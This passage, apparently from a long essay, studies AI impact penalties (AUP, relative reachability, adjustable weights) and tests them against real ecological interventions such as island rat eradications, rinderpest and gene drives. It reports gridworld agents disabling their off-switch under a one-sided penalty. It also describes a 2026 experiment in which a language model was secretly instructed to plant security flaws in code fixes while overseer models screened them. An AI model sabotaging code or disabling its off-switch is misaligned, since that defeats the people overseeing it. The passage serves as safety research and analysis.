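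Lindner and colleagues point out that β can also represent a limit on deviation, since a penalised system may behave like one that maximises its reward within some limit. A designer could impose the limit directly. On the island, a limit of 0.3 would forbid depopulation and, with the one-sided measure, allow the removal of the rats. But the system would choose the plan that ends the most suffering within the limit, which is to exterminate the lizards.

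### Finding a weight by trial

On a real island nobody would know the rewards and deviations this precisely, so a designer would have to find β by trial and error. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), an earlier version of the paper that introduced AUP, suggests that a designer can start with a high β and lower it until the system does something useful. Starting high reduces the risk of releasing a system that is not cautious enough.

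Lindner and colleagues reply that this procedure can skip the useful range, going from a β at which the system does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the range may be very small and hard to find safely. With the suffering-minimising reward, the island has no useful range. If a designer starts at β = 20 and lowers it by 1 at a time, the system will stay idle down to 14. At 13, its first effective behaviour will be to depopulate the island, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

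A value of β that works on one task may also fail on the next. If a designer doubles every task reward, β must double as well to produce the same behaviour. The suffering scores on the island have no natural unit, so the β used with them has no natural unit either.

### Gridworld tests

The first experiments used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, in which a system learns by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues gave the system a task reward and used a separate score, hidden from the system, to record whether it had also behaved as its designers wanted. For each penalty in each gridworld, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. The results therefore show what a penalty can achieve when someone who already knows the right behaviour chooses its weight.

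Each score is an average over 20 runs, scaled so that 0 means the unwanted behaviour and 1 the best possible. In one gridworld, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner where nobody can recover it. A system with no penalty took that route and scored 0. Relative reachability and AUP both brought the score close to 1, whichever baseline they used. In the sushi restaurant, a system with no penalty scored 0.8. Combining either measure with the starting-state baseline lowered this to 0, because the system took the customer's dish off the belt.

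The vase on the conveyor belt is the closest of these tests to rescuing the seabirds, since the task is to save something from destruction. With the stepwise baseline, every penalty performed well, including two-sided ones that penalise saving the vase, so two-sided penalties do not always prevent a rescue. But the system earned 50 points for the rescue and nothing for any harmful alternative, so a low β was enough. The suffering-minimising reward on the island instead favours a harmful alternative over the rescue.

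Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, in which the system could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The system earned 1 point for finishing the task, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead, with β at 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary goals, got the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, with the inaction baseline and β at 0.2, got it in three, and a system with no penalty got it in two.

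The researchers also changed one part of AUP at a time. When they made the measure one-sided, the system disabled its off-switch, because the measure no longer penalised gains in ability. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result for one-sided measures with the inaction baseline. The change that makes a penalty better for the seabirds also removed a protection that AUP's designers wanted.

One result resembles the island calculation. Reaching the goal ended the run, and with it the system's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for success was β and the net reward was 1 − β. When β was above 1, the system never went to the goal. In one gridworld, a simpler version of AUP that learned without planning ahead left its off-switch alone only when β was above 1. A β that high would have stopped this version from finishing the task in the other gridworlds that had a goal to reach.

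### Living patterns in SafeLife

These gridworlds had only dozens of possible states and one side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* describes a test of AUP in SafeLife, a simulated world with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The system moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Its reward does not depend on green cells, and the side-effect score measures how much their final arrangement differs from what it would have been without the system. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

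Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli chose four tasks. Three reward the system for making grey cells in marked areas, and the fourth, prune-still-easy, rewards it for removing red cells. The researchers used a two-sided measure with a single auxiliary goal, which they generated by compressing images of the world into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

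| Task | What earns reward | Task reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | making grey cells | higher | 28% as large |
| append-still, with more green cells | making grey cells | lower | 63% as large |
| append-spawn, with a source of new yellow cells | making grey cells | 111% as large | 39% as large |
| prune-still-easy | removing red cells | about the same | about 75% as large |

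The task in the last row is the closest to removing an invasive species. The penalty did not stop the system from removing red cells, which is some evidence that AUP can tolerate a removal when the task rewards it. The penalty also reduced side effects less than in any other task. But the patterns in this task are static, so the red cells don't spread and destroy the green ones as rats destroy a seabird colony. The experiment therefore doesn't test how AUP handles a removal that lets something else recover.

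The system did worse at the tasks under a cruder penalty, which penalised every cell that differed from the starting state, whether or not the change was reversible. On prune-still-easy, this penalty reduced side effects much more than AUP, but the system earned less reward. On append-spawn, the system usually earned no reward.

The researchers also varied β on append-still-easy, raising it gradually during training to a different final value in each test:

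| Final β | Task reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first increase in the penalty halved the side effects and reduced the reward by only 2%. After that, the reward fell faster than the side effects. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, side effects fell by 55% and the reward by 61%. At β = 5, the system caused no side effects because it had stopped moving.

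Timing also mattered. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, if β is too large, the system has no time to adapt what it has learned and avoids the penalty by doing nothing. Results also varied with the randomly generated worlds, which may be why AUP left 28% of the side effects on append-still-easy in the main comparison but 52% in the test of different weights. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one lowered the reward from 30.9 to 0.2, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the smaller gridworlds.

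### A weight that adjusts itself

The gridworld and SafeLife results date from 2018 to 2020. More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty modelled on AUP to language models. Their method changes β while the system is in use, so the designer doesn't have to pick a fixed value.

At each step the system has several possible actions, including a cautious fallback, and gives each one a utility score. A group of overseers, which may be smaller language models, then score the same actions. An action's deviation is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between the score for that action and the score for the fallback. The system takes the action with the highest utility after subtracting β times the deviation. It then receives a loss between 0 and 1 for any harm done, and β changes:

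new β = old β + η × (loss − target)

The target is the average loss users will accept, and η controls the size of each adjustment. A harmful action raises β, while a harmless one lowers it slightly.

The method comes with a guarantee. After n steps,

average loss ≤ target + ((β̄ − β₀)/η + 1)/n

Here β₀ is the starting weight and β̄ is the weight above which the system always takes the fallback. As in the break-even calculation, β̄ is the largest ratio of utility gain to deviation for any action. The extra term shrinks as n grows, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the system meets. The guarantee assumes that every action except the fallback has some deviation, that the system learns the true loss after each step, and that the fallback is harmless.

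A guarantee about averages is a poor fit for depopulation. Suppose a system with the suffering-minimising reward manages a long series of islands identical to the invented one, and its managers count each depopulation as a loss of 1. They set the target at 5%, η at 0.3 and the starting β at 0. Each depopulation then raises β by 0.285, so the system empties 47 islands before β passes 13.3. After that it empties about one island in twenty and does nothing on the rest, so it never removes the rats. Overman and Bayati warn that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

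The assumption that the fallback is harmless also fails on the island, where the seabirds die out if the system does nothing. If the managers also counted that extinction as a loss, each idle step would raise β and make the system even less likely to intervene.

In their main test, Overman and Bayati had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough fix had the highest utility, but in a random half of the cases the model had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in it. A minimal fix served as the fallback. Ten overseers, all runs of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix alongside four random files from the project.

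Without a penalty, the method always chose the thorough fix, which solved 29.0% of the problems but contained a planted flaw 55.0% of the time. Always choosing the minimal fix solved 12.0%, with no planted flaws. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the method let through planted flaws in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems, about half as many as without a penalty. Relaxing the target to 25% raised the share solved to 19.7%, with planted flaws in 21.0% of cases.

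Some of that loss came from rejecting sabotaged fixes, but probably not all of it. If sound and sabotaged fixes solved problems equally often, a reviewer who used the thorough fix whenever it was sound and the minimal one otherwise would have solved about 20% of the problems. The gap between that figure and 14.3% is a rough estimate of how much sound work the penalty blocked.

The loss was smaller in text-based adventure games, where the system earned points for success and the researchers counted avoidable ethical violations. They ran each of two games ten times, for 100 steps per run. With a target of 5%, violations fell from 21.5% to 6.2% in one game and from 30.0% to 6.1% in the other, and the reward fell by about 27% in both. With a target of 15%, the first game's reward did not fall. Safe choices often earned points there too, so the penalty had few beneficial actions to suppress.

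The researchers also compared their adjustable β with AUP at a fixed β of 0.2, in a gridworld with eight animal species that were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The system had to reach a goal without entering squares that contained animals. Both methods harmed animals on nearly the same share of steps, about 22.5% for AUP and 22.9% for the adjustable β, but the adjustable β earned a reward of 70 against AUP's 62. In a sample winter run of 70 steps, the fixed penalty kept the system waiting for up to 33 steps in a row. With the adjustable penalty, the system explored nearly twice as many squares but harmed 55 animals instead of 19. Overman and Bayati defend this trade-off as correct because each square contained fewer animals.

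### What the experiments leave out

All these tests record how much of the assigned task a system completes and how much harm it does. None counts the unexpected benefits a system forgoes because of a penalty, such as the free carbon capture that Lindner and colleagues imagine. Krakovna and colleagues also did not build a gridworld to test how often a two-sided measure obstructs desirable change.

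The 2026 method has the same problem. Suppose its overseers score the fallback at 6 out of 10. An action they score at 9 then has the same deviation as one they score at 3, so the penalty rises as much when they prefer an action to the fallback as when they distrust it. The published results of the software test do not show how often the method rejected a fix because the overseers thought it better than the minimal one.

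SafeLife could provide a more direct test. Researchers could make the red cells spread and kill the green ones, reward the system for removing red cells, and count how many green cells survive with and without a penalty. They would also need a new side-effect score. The current one compares the green cells with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, so it would count every green cell saved from the red ones as a side effect.

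## Beneficial interventions that caused large ecological change

No AI system with an impact penalty has managed a real ecosystem, so the best evidence on how many good projects a penalty would stop comes from projects people have carried out without one. If the most helpful of these had changed little, a designer could choose a β high enough to prevent depopulation without blocking them. An inaction baseline also requires ecologists to estimate what would have happened without each project, and they sometimes disagree.

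### Clearing islands of invasive mammals

Conservationists have attempted rescues like the invented island's on hundreds of real islands. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate an invasive vertebrate on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. More than half targeted rats, and nearly all the successful rat eradications used poison. Excluding unfinished attempts and islands that the animals later reinvaded, 88% of all the attempts succeeded. Among the common targets, mice had the lowest success rate, at 73%.

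Jones, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive mammal eradication on islands results in substantial conservation gains*, looked for the effects of 251 eradications on 181 islands. They found that 236 native animal species benefited and seven suffered harm to whole populations. Four threatened species moved to a lower category of extinction risk afterwards, and none moved to a higher one.

Those 236 species make up 596 separate populations. Of these, 194 were already living on the islands and did better. The other 402 live where there had been none; 163 arrived on their own and people brought in 239. Suppose a deviation measure records only whether each population on these islands is present. The eradications removed about 251 populations and made room for 402, so a two-sided measure, which counts both losses and gains, would record about 653 changes, 62% of them native animals arriving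 or coming back. Under the same measure, a programme that killed the same rats, goats and cats and then kept every native species away would receive a penalty of only about 251. A one-sided measure, which counts only losses, would give both programmes about 251.

Future projects would face the same problem. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, a modelling study of threatened island vertebrates, estimates that controlling or eradicating invasive mammals could prevent 41–75% of the population losses it predicts. A two-sided measure would count every prevented loss as a deviation.

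Removing rats is also less permanent than in the invented island example. Spatz and colleagues record 545 rat eradications that lasted and 135 that reinvasion later undid. Rats can return on a single boat, but the extinction of a seabird that bred only on that island is irreversible.

The evidence for benefits is wide-ranging but limited. Jones and colleagues relied on expert interviews as well as published work, because they found only 22 studies that documented how particular species responded, and few of those included numbers. They think further benefits went unrecorded, but harms could have gone unrecorded too, especially to insects, which few teams monitor. They also warn that some eradications shift a whole ecosystem into a different state, and that such shifts are hard to class as good or bad without considering the managers' goals. Whether the deaths of the invasive animals count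 against the benefit is a separate value judgment.

### Macquarie Island after the cats

Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica, is the best-known example of an eradication with a bad side effect. People brought cats there in about 1820 and rabbits in 1878, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*. The cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year when rangers began eradicating them. By 2001 the cats were gone, and several kinds of petrel began to breed on the island, including grey petrels, which had been absent for over 80 years. But the rabbits multiplied and stripped the vegetation from large parts of the island.

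*Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) blamed the island's devastation on the removal of the cats, which had been eating the rabbits. *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* (Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) replied that the cats had never controlled the rabbits. Rangers had held rabbit numbers down since 1978 by releasing the Myxoma virus almost every year. The virus supply faltered from 1999 and ran out in 2006. The cats and the virus therefore disappeared at nearly the same time, just when two decades of plant growth had left the rabbits plenty to eat.

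Dowding and colleagues point out that, over the full run of data, the virus and rainfall best predicted rabbit numbers. Cats became a significant predictor only when Bergstrom's group left the virus out of the model. Rabbits had also reached high densities before 1978, while cats were present. Bergstrom's group still held that cats had been keeping rabbit numbers down. The objections make it doubtful that cat removal alone explains the increase in rabbits, though it may well have contributed.

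The two groups in effect disagree about the inaction baseline. If cats controlled the rabbits, the island would have kept its plants without intervention, and the bare hillsides count as deviation from the baseline. If the failing virus supply was to blame, the rabbits would have stripped the hillsides anyway, and a system that removed the cats would incur no penalty for the damage. The penalty could therefore be very different depending on which group is right, and a system computing it would have to settle a question that ecologists could not settle with decades of rabbit counts. The returning petrels add to a two-sided penalty in either case.

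In 2007 the Tasmanian and Australian governments funded a $25 million campaign to eradicate rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island. Teams dropped poison bait from the air, then sent in hunters with trained dogs to find the surviving rabbits (Springer, 2016). Officials declared the island free of all three species in 2014. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* quotes a biologist who walked through tussock grass twice his own height on slopes where albatrosses nest.

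The intervention behind this recovery also harmed brown skuas, large predatory seabirds that had come to depend on rabbits for food. More than 500 died after eating poisoned carcasses. *Bottom-up effect of eradications* reports that the density of skua nests fell from 7.14 to 3.73 per square kilometre in the first three years and then began to recover. Breeding success fell from about one chick per nest to as low as 0.38, with little sign of recovery.

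Suppose a single AI system had run both campaigns. On Bergstrom's account, the original inaction baseline would favour the second campaign, because the regrowth brings the plants closer to how they would have been if the system had never acted. The stepwise baseline would penalise the regrowth, just as it penalises closing the front door in Krakovna's example.

### Dead eagles on Rat Island

In 1780, rats from a shipwreck reached Hawadax Island, in Alaska's Aleutian chain, and burrow-nesting seabirds disappeared. The island became known as Rat Island. In October 2008, helicopters dropped 46 tonnes of bait containing brodifacoum, a rat poison that is also highly toxic to birds. Two years later, the organisations behind the project announced that the rats were gone.

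Salmon and Paul (2010), in *The Rat Island Rat Eradication Project*, reviewed what else the bait had killed. Surveyors found the carcasses of 46 bald eagles, more than twice the island's known population of 22, along with 320 glaucous-winged gulls and 54 other birds. Laboratory tests implicated the poison in the deaths of 12 of the 16 eagles and 24 of the 34 gulls tested. The gulls had eaten bait or poisoned rats, and the eagles had eaten the rats and gulls. The reviewers concluded that the birds died mainly because the team had abandoned its plan and applied too much bait too quickly.

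Jones and colleagues report that the gulls' nest and population counts both rose at least tenfold within a year. Eleven years after the eradication, the change had spread to the seashore. Rats had displaced the shorebirds that feed there, and *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal* describes a dramatic shift in the balance of seaweed and invertebrates on the rocks after the birds returned.

Measuring only the size of the changes would give these events the wrong weight. About 420 birds died, prompting an official review, but the return of birds and the changes to the shoreline, which were intended or welcome, were a much larger departure from what would have happened without the project. A list of the species present would not reflect the gull deaths at all.

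But an impact penalty could have helped here. The planned and heavier doses of bait had the same purpose, but the heavier dose killed more non-target birds. If the deviation measure counted individual birds over the short term, the penalty would have favoured the planned dose. Like walking around the vase, using the planned dose is a choice of method, and it leaves open whether to remove the rats.

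### Rinderpest and the Serengeti

Vaccinating cattle caused the largest change in this record. Rinderpest, a virus related to measles, spread from cattle to the wildebeest of the Serengeti in East Africa and killed many of their calves. Vaccinating the cattle around the ecosystem removed the source of infection, and the disease declined rapidly among wildebeest in the early 1960s. In 2011, international agencies declared rinderpest extinct in the wild.

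The wildebeest population grew from roughly 240,000 in 1960 to about 1.3 million. Holdo, Sinclair and colleagues (2009) traced the effects in *A Disease-Mediated Trophic Cascade in the Serengeti*, using records from 1960 to 2003. More wildebeest ate more grass, which left less dry grass to burn, so fires covered less ground and killed fewer young trees. Tree density fell until the mid-1970s and rose afterwards.

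The researchers compared ten statistical models of these changes. In the best one, wildebeest numbers and the seasonal pattern of rain determined how much land burned, and fire alone determined the change in tree density. It explained about three quarters of the variation in each. A model with fire, fitted only to data from after 1980, also reproduced the earlier decline in trees, while models based on elephants or annual rainfall did badly. The evidence for the role of grass is weak, because nobody had measured the amount of grass across the ecosystem over those years. *Anthropogenic modifications to fire regimes in the wider Serengeti-Mara ecosystem* adds that growing human populations around the protected areas change how the land is used.

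Holdo and colleagues estimate that the trees and soils went from releasing carbon to absorbing about a million tonnes a year. That figure comes from a simulation and is less certain than the growth of the herd. They also warn that the change could quickly reverse if disease, drought or hunting cut the herd again.

If the inaction baseline leaves the cattle unvaccinated, a two-sided measure counts a million extra wildebeest, the extra trees and the carbon. The difference from that baseline grows for decades, so the penalty depends heavily on how far ahead the system simulates. A one-sided measure counts mainly the lost grass and the lost virus. If it records only which animal species are present, the penalty may be close to zero, because the virus is not an animal and the wildebeest were already there. The penalty for the same campaign could therefore be among the largest for any intervention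 in history or almost nothing, depending on the measure.

The end of rinderpest is harder to judge by the welfare of the wildebeest. Fewer calves died of the disease, but food then became the main limit on the herd, so deaths from hunger replaced some of the deaths from infection. A system that only minimises suffering might count a million more wildebeest as a loss because many of them will go hungry.

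### The retreat and return of the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. A female lays her eggs in a wound, and the infestation can kill an untreated animal. It affects livestock, wild mammals and occasionally people.

American scientists developed a way to control the fly by releasing sterile males. Females mate only once, so those that mate with a sterile male leave no offspring, and the population shrinks after aircraft drop millions of sterile males over an infested area. The US Department of Agriculture dates the country's eradication of the fly to 1966, according to Craw's *Flesh-eating screwworm found in Texas, sparking fears for U.S. cattle*. Later campaigns pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America. For about 30 years, sterile flies from a facility in Panama mostly contained it near the border with Colombia.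 The department has estimated that the fly's absence saves the US economy nearly $3 billion a year, a figure based on data from the late 1990s, according to NPR Illinois' *A once-eradicated livestock parasite is back in the U.S* (2026).

The screwworm fly crossed the Panama barrier in 2022 and moved north. On 3 June 2026 officials confirmed it in a three-week-old calf in La Pryor, about 50 miles from the Mexican border. It was the first case in Texas since 1966, according to WTOP's *Screwworm fly detected in Texas decades after cattle threat was largely eradicated* (2026). Detections fell sharply in August and September and then picked up again. By 1 November the total was 79 and the fly had reached New Mexico and Arizona, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026). Eleven days later the total was 130, of which 67 were still active, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm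 cases rise to 130* (2026). All were domestic animals except two elk. Wild animals are harder to check, so these two cases may not show how far the fly has spread among them. An outbreak in the Florida Keys in 2016 mostly affected wild deer.

Officials plan to stop the fly the same way as before, by releasing sterile flies. A $750 million plant under construction in Texas will produce 300 million of them a week at full capacity, but it will not be ready until 2027.

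The intervention removed only one species of fly from part of its range, and the species still lives in South America, but it affected an enormous number of animals. A one-sided measure would count the missing flies, while a two-sided measure would also count every cow and deer that survived because the flies were gone.

Screwworm control also exposes a fault in the stepwise baseline. Keeping the fly out takes a constant supply of sterile males. At each step, doing nothing means the releases stop and the screwworm returns, so continuing them counts as a deviation. A system running the Panama plant under a two-sided stepwise penalty would be penalized every year for the cattle and deer it kept alive. Under a starting-state baseline from, say, 1990, the fly's return would be the deviation, and the system would have a reason to prevent it.

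### Malaria mosquitoes and gene drives

The mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* is one of the main carriers of malaria in Africa, and the World Health Organization estimates that the disease kills around 600,000 people a year. Suppressing the mosquito could prevent a large share of these deaths. The effects on other wildlife are less certain, but existing evidence suggests they would be small.

Collins, Bonds and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of the removal or reduction in density of the malaria mosquito*, reviewed what eats *Anopheles gambiae* and what competes with it. They found no predator that depends on it. The closest was an East African jumping spider that prefers mosquitoes full of blood but also catches other prey. The larvae live mostly in small, temporary pools, where other mosquitoes could take their place. Some evidence of such a replacement comes from western Kenya, where *An. gambiae*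 became scarce after people began sleeping under insecticide-treated nets, and a close relative, *Anopheles arabiensis*, became the dominant malaria mosquito. Replacement could limit the effect on the food web, but it could also reduce the benefit against malaria, since *An. arabiensis* carries the disease too. The review relied on known feeding habits, so it cannot rule out a dependence that nobody has looked for.

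Gene drives could suppress the mosquito across a much wider area. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. It can therefore spread through a population even if it reduces fertility.

Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) built a gene drive that disrupts *doublesex*, a gene that female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with one altered copy can still breed and pass it on, while females with two are sterile and cannot bite. In small cages, the drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations died out. Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021) got the same result within a year in larger cages, under conditions closer to those in the wild.

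Nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild by the end of 2025. Target Malaria, a research consortium, released sterile males without a gene drive in Burkina Faso in 2019. It released another strain without a drive in August 2025, and within weeks the government ordered it to stop its work. The same year, researchers in Tanzania reported laboratory mosquitoes that suppress malaria parasites from local patients. These insects can't spread the modification on their own, but it could later be combined with a gene drive. Because it alters mosquitoes instead of eliminating them, it could protect people with even less ecological change. Such a release would need approval under environmental law.

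If the cage results hold in the wild, suppression would remove at most a few closely related species out of more than 3,000 kinds of mosquito. A measure with one goal per species would assign this a very small penalty. If a two-sided measure also counted human deaths, the hundreds of thousands of lives saved each year would make up most of the penalty. A measure based on reachable states might assign the largest penalty, because a drive that has spread across a continent may be impossible to recall.

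### Wolves in Yellowstone and cattle at Oostvaardersplassen

The size of an ecological change can be hard to measure even when the change is intended, as in rewilding. Ecologists still disagree about how much reintroduced wolves changed Yellowstone National Park. The US government released 31 wolves from Canada there in 1995 and 1996, about 70 years after hunters and rangers had wiped out the park's wolves. The northern elk herd fell from around 19,000 to about 4,000 by 2013, but bears, cougars, drought and human hunters also contributed to the decline.

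According to the popular account, fewer elk meant less browsing, so willows and aspens grew back along the streams and other wildlife followed. *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* (Ripple, Beschta and colleagues, 2025) reported that willow crown volume increased by about 1,500% between 2001 and 2020. MacNulty and colleagues objected that part of the study's reasoning was circular because it had calculated those volumes from the plants' heights.

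By contrast, Hobbs, Johnston and colleagues (2024) had concluded from a 20-year field experiment that the return of large predators had not restored the streamside vegetation. They fenced some willows off from browsing animals and built small dams to raise the water table, as beavers once had. An experiment is better evidence of cause than a trend, but theirs covered particular streams and not the whole park. After thirty years of study, it is therefore still unclear whether the wolves mainly affected the elk or also changed the plants and rivers. The penalty for releasing them would be small in the first case and very large in the second.

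A large ecological change can also turn out badly, as it did at Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced reserve of about 56 square kilometres in the Netherlands. From the 1980s its managers introduced cattle, horses and red deer to graze the land in place of extinct wild herds, and largely left them alone. The animals had no predators and could not leave, so the herds grew until food ran short. In the winter of 2017–18, the number of large grazers fell from more than 5,000 to fewer than 2,000. Rangers shot most of those that died, to spare them from starving. Protesters threw hay over the fences, and the provincial government then ended the hands-off policy and ordered a much smaller herd.

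An impact penalty might have prevented this disaster at the outset, since bringing in the herds changed the marsh far more than leaving it alone would have. But if an AI system had taken charge in the autumn of 2017, a two-sided penalty with an inaction baseline would have penalized it for each animal that survived because it provided food, and would not have penalized it for letting the animals starve.

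### Vaccines and contraceptives

Some measures that help wild animals directly have caused much less ecological change. In 1978, Swiss veterinarians put out chicken heads containing rabies vaccine for foxes to eat. Other countries adopted the method using manufactured baits, and *The elimination of fox rabies from Europe* (Freuling, Hampson and colleagues, 2013) credits it with clearing the disease from most of western and central Europe. Vaccinated foxes avoid a painful death from rabies, and people and their dogs are safer.

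Fox numbers rose in several countries as rabies retreated. In Switzerland, Schweiger and colleagues (2007) linked the growing fox population to a rise in human infections with a dangerous tapeworm that foxes carry. Still, the foxes live in the same places and eat the same things as before. A two-sided measure would count the additional foxes, but this change is much smaller than the change in the Serengeti's trees.

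Fertility control can be similarly gentle. On Assateague Island, off the US east coast, rangers have darted wild mares with a contraceptive vaccine since 1994, because the horses were damaging the dunes and marshes. The herd fell from a peak of about 175 to fewer than 100 over two decades, without a mass removal. Mares also lived longer, since pregnancy and nursing wear them down. The vaccine wears off in most mares if rangers stop giving it early enough.

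Both measures of deviation penalise the smaller herd equally, because there are fewer horses than there would have been without contraception. The penalty is modest at Assateague, but it would rise steadily if the rangers kept darting mares until no foals were born. Unusually, the size of the change matches something people care about, because a contraceptive programme that keeps a herd healthy is penalised less than one that eliminates it.

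### Size and benefit compared

| Intervention | How much changed | Could it be undone? | Main gains and harms | Penalty with an inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 island eradications | 251 invasive populations gone, 402 native ones established | Often; rats can reinvade | 236 native species gained, 7 harmed | Two-sided: mostly for the natives. One-sided: for the invaders |
| Macquarie Island's cats | Seabirds returned, rabbits surged, plants vanished | Plants regrew after a second campaign | Petrels gained; vegetation lost | Depends on a disputed cause |
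| Rat Island | Birds returned, shoreline community shifted | Yes, if rats reinvade | Native birds gained; about 420 birds died | Larger for the recovery than for the deaths |
| End of rinderpest | About a million more wildebeest, less fire, more trees | Yes, through a new epidemic or drought | Cattle owners and wildebeest gained; hunger limits the herd | Very large or near zero, depending on what it counts |
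| Screwworm eradication | One fly gone from North and Central America | Yes; it returned in 2026 | Livestock, pets and wild mammals gained | Small by species, large by animals saved |
| Suppressing *Anopheles gambiae* | Probably little beyond the mosquito | Uncertain with a gene drive | Could save many human lives | Small unless it counts people |
| Yellowstone wolves | Far fewer elk; effect on plants disputed | Yes, by removing the wolves | Wolves gained; elk lost | Moderate to very large |
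| Oostvaardersplassen | Large herds, then mass deaths | Mostly, by reducing the herds | Grazed habitat gained; animals starved | Large for the herds, none for letting them starve |
| Fox rabies vaccination | Somewhat more foxes | Yes | Foxes, dogs and people gained; some tapeworm risk | Small |
| Assateague contraception | Fewer horses | Mostly | Mares, dunes and marshes gained; fewer foals | Small |

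Larger ecological changes were not consistently more beneficial in these cases. The end of rinderpest and the herds at Oostvaardersplassen both transformed a landscape, but only the end of rinderpest is a success that many people would want to repeat. Fox vaccination and perhaps mosquito suppression are among the smallest changes, yet mosquito suppression could be worth more to people than everything else in the table. The table probably overstates how much change a typical good intervention causes, because these cases are famous and ecologists tend to study dramatic changes more closely than subtle ones. But it does show that some of the most valuable interventions caused very large changes.

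A high β could permit vaccination and contraception, but it would rule out eradicating rinderpest if the measure counts wildebeest. A β low enough to permit a population change of a million large mammals would also permit much smaller changes, including the sterilisation of every mammal on an island the size of Hawadax.

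## Ecological uncertainty and a charge for irreversible loss

People can call the end of rinderpest a success because they know what happened afterwards. A system deciding whether to vaccinate the cattle would have had only a forecast, and forecasts about ecosystems are often wrong. The strongest reason to keep a penalty that ignores claimed benefits is that such claims are weak evidence if nobody can predict what an intervention will do.

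### What a forecast is worth

A short calculation shows how weak it can be. Suppose the true effects of interventions on animal welfare average zero and vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ. Forecasts miss the true effect by errors with a standard deviation of τ. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true effect is:

expected benefit = forecast × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

When σ and τ are both 10, a plan with a forecast benefit of 10 has an expected benefit of only 5. When τ is 30, the expected benefit is 1, so a penalty that blocks the plan sacrifices very little. Overestimation gets worse when a system compares thousands of plans, because the plan with the highest forecast is likely to be one whose forecast is too high.

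Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, argue that large interventions in the wild are in this position. Delon and Purves accept that animals' suffering gives people a reason to prevent it. They also accept, as advocates of intervention generally do, that people should intervene only if they are confident they won't make matters worse. But they argue that nobody can meet this condition now or in the foreseeable future.

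Many ecologists no longer expect an ecosystem to return to a single stable balance after a disturbance. It can settle into any of several regimes and shift abruptly between them once some quantity passes a threshold. Its history also affects where it ends up, so the same treatment could have different results in two similar places.

The next difficulty is that species depend on one another. Johannsen proposes using gene drives to lower the birth rates of fast-breeding prey, so that fewer animals are born only to die young. He cites a study of wall lizards in which 48 of 194 young reached maturity. But if fewer prey are born, predators could starve or eat the remaining prey to extinction. Johannsen suggests engineering plants that carnivores could live on. Delon and Purves reply that well-fed cats still hunt, and that plant-eating predators would compete with their former prey for food.

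An intervention can also reduce an ecosystem's resilience, meaning how much disturbance it can absorb without changing regime and how quickly it recovers. Resilience depends partly on having several species that do the same job, so that others can take over when one declines. Fast-breeding species recover quickly after bad years, and a lower birth rate would take that ability away. A loss of resilience also makes the ecosystem's response to the next intervention harder to predict. Climate change adds to the uncertainty because its course depends on what people decide to do about emissions.

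Delon and Purves conclude that large interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it. When the expected gain is zero, a moral difference between acts and omissions can decide whether to intervene. Whoever releases a gene drive causes the deaths that follow from it, but only allows the deaths that would have happened anyway. If causing harm is worse than allowing it, a justified intervention has to prevent much more harm than it causes. They do not try to prove that the difference matters in itself, but they add a practical reason for caution from Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who hold that people can damage a well-ordered ecosystem far more easily than they can improve it.

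An impact penalty with an inaction baseline has much the same structure, because it does not penalize what would have happened anyway. But the argument supports such a penalty less well than it first appears to. Delon and Purves do not object to small interventions with contained effects. They also accept that removing non-native predators could be justified if it made an ecosystem more resilient, though for reasons other than suffering. Removing the rats from the island fits that description fairly well.

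Discounting for uncertainty also penalises depopulation least, because an island without animals has no animal suffering, and predicting that takes no ecological model. In the formula above, τ is close to zero for depopulation, so its reward stays at about 5. If τ is three times σ for removing the rats, its task reward falls from the earlier 1 to 0.1. The discount would therefore push a suffering-minimising system further towards emptying the island.

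### The cost of doing nothing

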